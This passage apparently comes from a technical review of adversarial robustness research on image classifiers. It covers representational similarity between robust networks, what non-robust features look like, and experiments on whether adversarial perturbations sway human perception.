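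Matching can separate tails from ears. If the start image is a toucan and the target is a cat, matching the tail network's representation gives a toucan with a cat's tail. The ear network does not respond to this image. Across many such pairs, tails no longer predict ears, and the measured similarity falls.

Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. Average CKA was 0.67 on ordinary photographs but much lower on matched images. Similarity on matched images increased as the networks became more robust. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed the same measure in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* and found high similarity between adversarially trained ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

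Jones and colleagues proposed that different architectures end up with similar representations after robust training because it greatly restricts the functions a network can learn. This fits the account of non-robust features. A standard network can rely on many different fragile patterns, but adversarial training discourages the use of most of them, which leaves fewer ways to solve the task.

Part of the rise could also come from the matched images. An image matched to a robust network shows the target's visible object, so almost any accurate network should respond to it much as it responds to the target. An image matched to a standard network still shows the start image's object, and another network may respond to that object instead. This difference could also help explain why Jones and colleagues found an uneven overlap between robust and standard networks, since standard networks use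 visible patterns too, but robust ones do not use most of the fragile patterns. The overlap also fits the idea of entanglement, in which some fragile features are parts of robust ones.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared networks on matched images and ordinary photographs, using four measures of similarity and three datasets. For matched images, similarity between networks rose with robustness on every dataset. For ordinary photographs, it rose clearly on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet only one of the four measures showed a significant relationship. The ImageNet result suggests that the matched images do not fully explain the rise. The evidence that robust networks converge is weaker for CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of the D_R and D_NR experiments.

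Klabunde and colleagues also found that the more robust networks were, the less often they agreed on the labels of ordinary photographs. The disagreement seems to arise mainly in the final classifier. When they replaced the classifiers of robust ImageNet networks with newly trained ones, the networks agreed more often than either the original robust networks or the standard ones, even though the new classifiers were less accurate. So robust networks can have similar representations and still make different predictions.

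*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that adversarial examples transfer more easily between vision models with more similar representations. Sharing training data or tasks made models more similar, as Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer would predict.

### What do non-robust features look like?

People often call non-robust features incomprehensible, which can mean several things. A pattern may be too faint to see in a photograph but clear at higher contrast, as in the high-frequency images of Yin and colleagues. It may be visible but resemble nothing familiar. Or it may influence people who cannot describe it.

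Goh's linear features make the first two possibilities easier to examine, because each has one weight for every number in the image, so the weights themselves form a picture. To build a useful feature for frogs and trucks from weak, fragile directions, Goh added up all the directions whose robustness fell below a threshold:

Σ sign( E[ y · aᵢ·x ] ) · aᵢ

The sign makes each direction aᵢ count towards the class it weakly predicts. The combined picture is a sum of many fine patterns. It helps to tell frogs from trucks, but the construction doesn't require it to look like either.

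Ilyas and colleagues welcomed this as progress towards showing what non-robust features look like. The pictures need careful interpretation, because a recognisable shape in a non-robust feature could come from a robust pattern mixed with useless noise, as in Goh's "contaminated" example. Linear features are also much simpler than those of a deep network. However, Park and colleagues did find recognisable parts in universal perturbations of deep networks.

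### Do adversarial changes influence people?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often guess the labels that networks gave to images designed to fool the networks. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, questioned how much this revealed about perception. They found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely across participants and images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour or other superficial cues, and agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

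Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested smaller changes to natural photographs. In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw a perturbed image and chose between its true class and the class the attack targeted. They made more errors than when the same perturbation was flipped upside down, which largely removes its effect on networks. However, the perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, enough to obscure important details.

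Later experiments limited the change to between 2 and 16 levels and gave people unlimited time. In one, 389 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each pushed towards a different wrong class. For example, they might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Since both showed the same omelette, the visible object could not determine the answer. In other trials, participants picked the image more like the other target class, so a general preference for the clearer image could not explain the results.

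People chose the version that the attack predicted slightly more often than chance. With changes of two levels, they chose it 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. Across all the perturbation sizes tested in this experiment, people chose it on average about five to seven percentage points more often than chance. In a separate task with single images, people made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, so the attacks had not changed what the photographs appeared to show.

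The bias shows that people use some of the information in these perturbations, but that information may be robust. An attack can leak faint traces of visible features, as Goh showed for D_rand. Veerabadran and colleagues also built the perturbations from a group of networks, which favours patterns that many networks share. In another experiment, people preferred perturbations from networks based on self-attention, the method that vision transformers use. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with edge strength. Some of the influence may therefore come from shape cues.

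*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared perturbations from standard and robust ResNet-50 networks. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine Restricted ImageNet classes. The largest perturbations had an ℓ2 norm of 30, or about 20 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly over the image.

About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class when the perturbations came from a robust network at that budget. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Perturbations from a standard network barely affected people at the same budget. Blending the image with a photograph of the target class had no effect, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

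People were still less sensitive than a separately trained robust network, typically needing changes about twice as large to make the same share of errors. The attack worked better when guided by networks trained with a budget of 3 than by those trained with a budget of 1, but raising the training budget to 10 made it less efficient at disrupting people's answers.

The weak effect of standard perturbations here is compatible with the small bias that Veerabadran and colleagues measured. When people name the object in a single photograph, the visible object can overwhelm a faint signal. Comparing two versions of the same photograph avoids this because both versions show the same object. If people use some of a standard network's fragile patterns, they give them far less weight than the network does.
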